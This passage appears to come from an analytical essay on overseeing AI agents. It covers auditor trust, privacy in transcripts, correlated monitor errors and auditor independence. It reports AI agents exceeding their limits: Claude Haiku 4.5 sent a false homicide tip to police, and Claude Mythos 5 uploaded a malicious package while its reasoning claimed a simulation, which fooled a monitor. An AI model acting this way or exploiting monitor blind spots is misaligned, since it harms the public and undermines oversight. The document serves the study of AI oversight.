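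Experiments comparing human and AI auditors offer only indirect evidence on these questions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* tested whether people cheat. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford et al., 2022), professional auditors who received evidence contradicting a client's financial estimates proposed smaller corrections when it came from their firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist. People may likewise give less weight to an AI monitor's warning than to the same warning from a person.

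Neither experiment tested whether the public would trust one AI to audit another. Researchers could test this directly by describing to participants an AI that decides benefit claims, and varying whether a human inspector, another AI or both check its decisions. The error rates would have to be the same in every version, because otherwise people might prefer the more accurate auditor.

If AI systems had interests of their own, monitoring could wrong them, as it can wrong people, and people's approval wouldn't settle whether the monitoring was justified.

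### The people in the transcripts

Monitoring an agent often means monitoring people as well. Suppose a woman uses an agent to sort her email. Its transcript may include her sister's account of a miscarriage, and anyone who checks the transcript for misbehaviour could read it. The woman may have accepted the company's terms, but her sister didn't, and may not know the agent exists.

The problem can be worse when an agent misbehaves. In one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise and downloaded user data in bulk. The transcripts may contain some of that data. If so, anyone investigating the breach could see the details of people it had already harmed.

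Employees who work with agents are in a similar position. The research on people being monitored applies directly to them, even though the agent is the official target. Anthropic's risk report, for example, describes automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code, its programming agent. A junior programmer may not mind a classifier processing her basic questions, but may mind her manager reading them. In the German study of imagined workplace monitoring, people were less accepting of monitoring when managers could see the data. An employer could also start using the transcripts to evaluate her.

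Companies can protect users' privacy by showing reviewers only what an agent did, not what its user wrote. But if the agent deletes a folder, the reviewer needs to see the user's request to know whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent made a mistake. The same problem arises with threats in chatbot conversations, where removing private material can remove the context that explains them.

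### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer.

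Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything "destructive", but hadn't banned all form submissions. A monitor that checked only for violations of these rules could easily have missed the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the dates of what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
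|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test records and stops the tests | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make public statements | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Both complaints were about results, because the police wanted Anthropic to prevent such tips, notice any that got through and report them promptly. A human monitor could have failed just as badly at these tasks.

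Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tasks it considered less risky until later. That order makes sense if hacking is the main danger, but the web-page task put the model in contact with members of the public and public agencies, who did not know they were part of a test. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, although it had been confident enough to stop the tests nine days earlier.

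If a duty to report incidents began only once a company knew about them, a company with poor monitoring could meet its reporting deadlines while the people affected waited for months. To meet the expectations of the Philadelphia police, a company would need to both find and report incidents quickly.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. No detective acted on the tip because the notification email went to spam. The police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but nobody at the department had reviewed the tip. If the email had passed the spam filter, a person would presumably have vetted the tip, but a more detailed false tip might have passed that review too. A filter that discards vague, anonymous tips could also discard one from a frightened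 witness.

The statement came from one police department, not a survey of the public, and the police had a particular reason to be angry because the tip concerned a real victim. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor can miss an error because it resembles the system it checks. Both may have learned from the same examples, or their designers may have overlooked the same danger. A monitor can also fail by accepting the agent's own explanation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did.

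In the most serious of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads such reasoning on the transcripts. The monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed this one, because it took the reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

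Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the monitor's mistake came at least partly from the story told in the rest of the transcript, not simply from AI models being unable to recognise the real internet.

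People monitored by software usually complain that it judges them without enough context. Here the monitor had plenty of context, much of it written by the system under suspicion. One remedy would be to use two monitors, one that reads the system's reasoning and another that sees only its actions and their results. The second would probably raise more false alarms, since it couldn't see innocent explanations.

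A second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions and the first monitor misses 100. The table shows how many of those 100 the second monitor would also miss.

| Second monitor | Share it misses overall | Share it misses of the first monitor's 100 | Actions that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 10% | 100% | 100 |
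| A similar model | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| A person with unrelated errors | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| A model with unrelated errors | 10% | 10% | 10 |

In this example, the person is much less accurate than the similar model but slightly more useful as a second check. A company that tested each monitor separately would choose the similar model. To find the overlap, it would have to give both monitors the same cases and count how many both missed.

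In practice, it is hard to find AI models whose errors are unrelated. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions isn't the same as monitoring agents, but the result suggests that buying a monitor from a different company would help less than one might hope.

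People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. A human reviewer who read Mythos 5's confident reasoning might also have believed it, particularly after a long day of reading harmless transcripts.

### Who people want in charge

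Surveys suggest that the public wants outsiders to oversee AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while fewer chose the government or the companies themselves. In a British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the same year, over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the authorities be able to stop the use of a dangerous AI product.

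The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Independent experts may be popular partly because they belong to neither group. The word "independent" also makes them sound attractive before people know who they are or who pays them.

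The 2026 Canadian polls described earlier found a similar mix of demands and distrust. The American and British surveys were done before the break-ins and the Philadelphia tip, so support for outside oversight may have grown since.

These surveys asked which institution should be responsible, which doesn't show whether people would accept that institution using AI to do the work. People who chose "independent experts" may have imagined humans reading the transcripts, but experts who had to check millions of them would need software to read nearly all of them. A better survey would ask separately who should choose the monitor, who should run it and who should be responsible for its mistakes.

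### Hiring an outside auditor

An outside auditor is less independent when the company it audits chooses and pays it, because it then has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this problem with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

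The experiment changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model acted recklessly. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to care about who appoints and pays AI auditors. A shared fund could pay them without letting any company choose its own auditor. But the field has so few experts that many auditors would probably have worked for the companies or hope to do so later.

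Auditors also need access. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four break-ins. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary, but an auditor with a legal right to continue investigating wouldn't have to rely on that promise.

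Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic also reinterpreted the other three incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic made both corrections itself before METR had reported anything, though the prospect of outside review may have encouraged more careful work.

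Publication matters as well, because a private audit can't reassure anyone outside the company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act harmfully on their own, together with an internal review and an external one by METR, so readers could check whether METR agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. The company can still decide whether to publish such a review unless a law or contract requires publication.

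Even an auditor with no financial ties to a company could miss the same problems as the company's monitor if it used the same model to read the transcripts. Having people read a random sample would help find common problems but not rare ones. If they read 1,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan did not flag and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% contained a problem, which could still be 1.4 million transcripts. Auditors would learn more about rare failures by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour without telling the company which ones they were, much as Duolingo planted false alerts among its proctors' cases.
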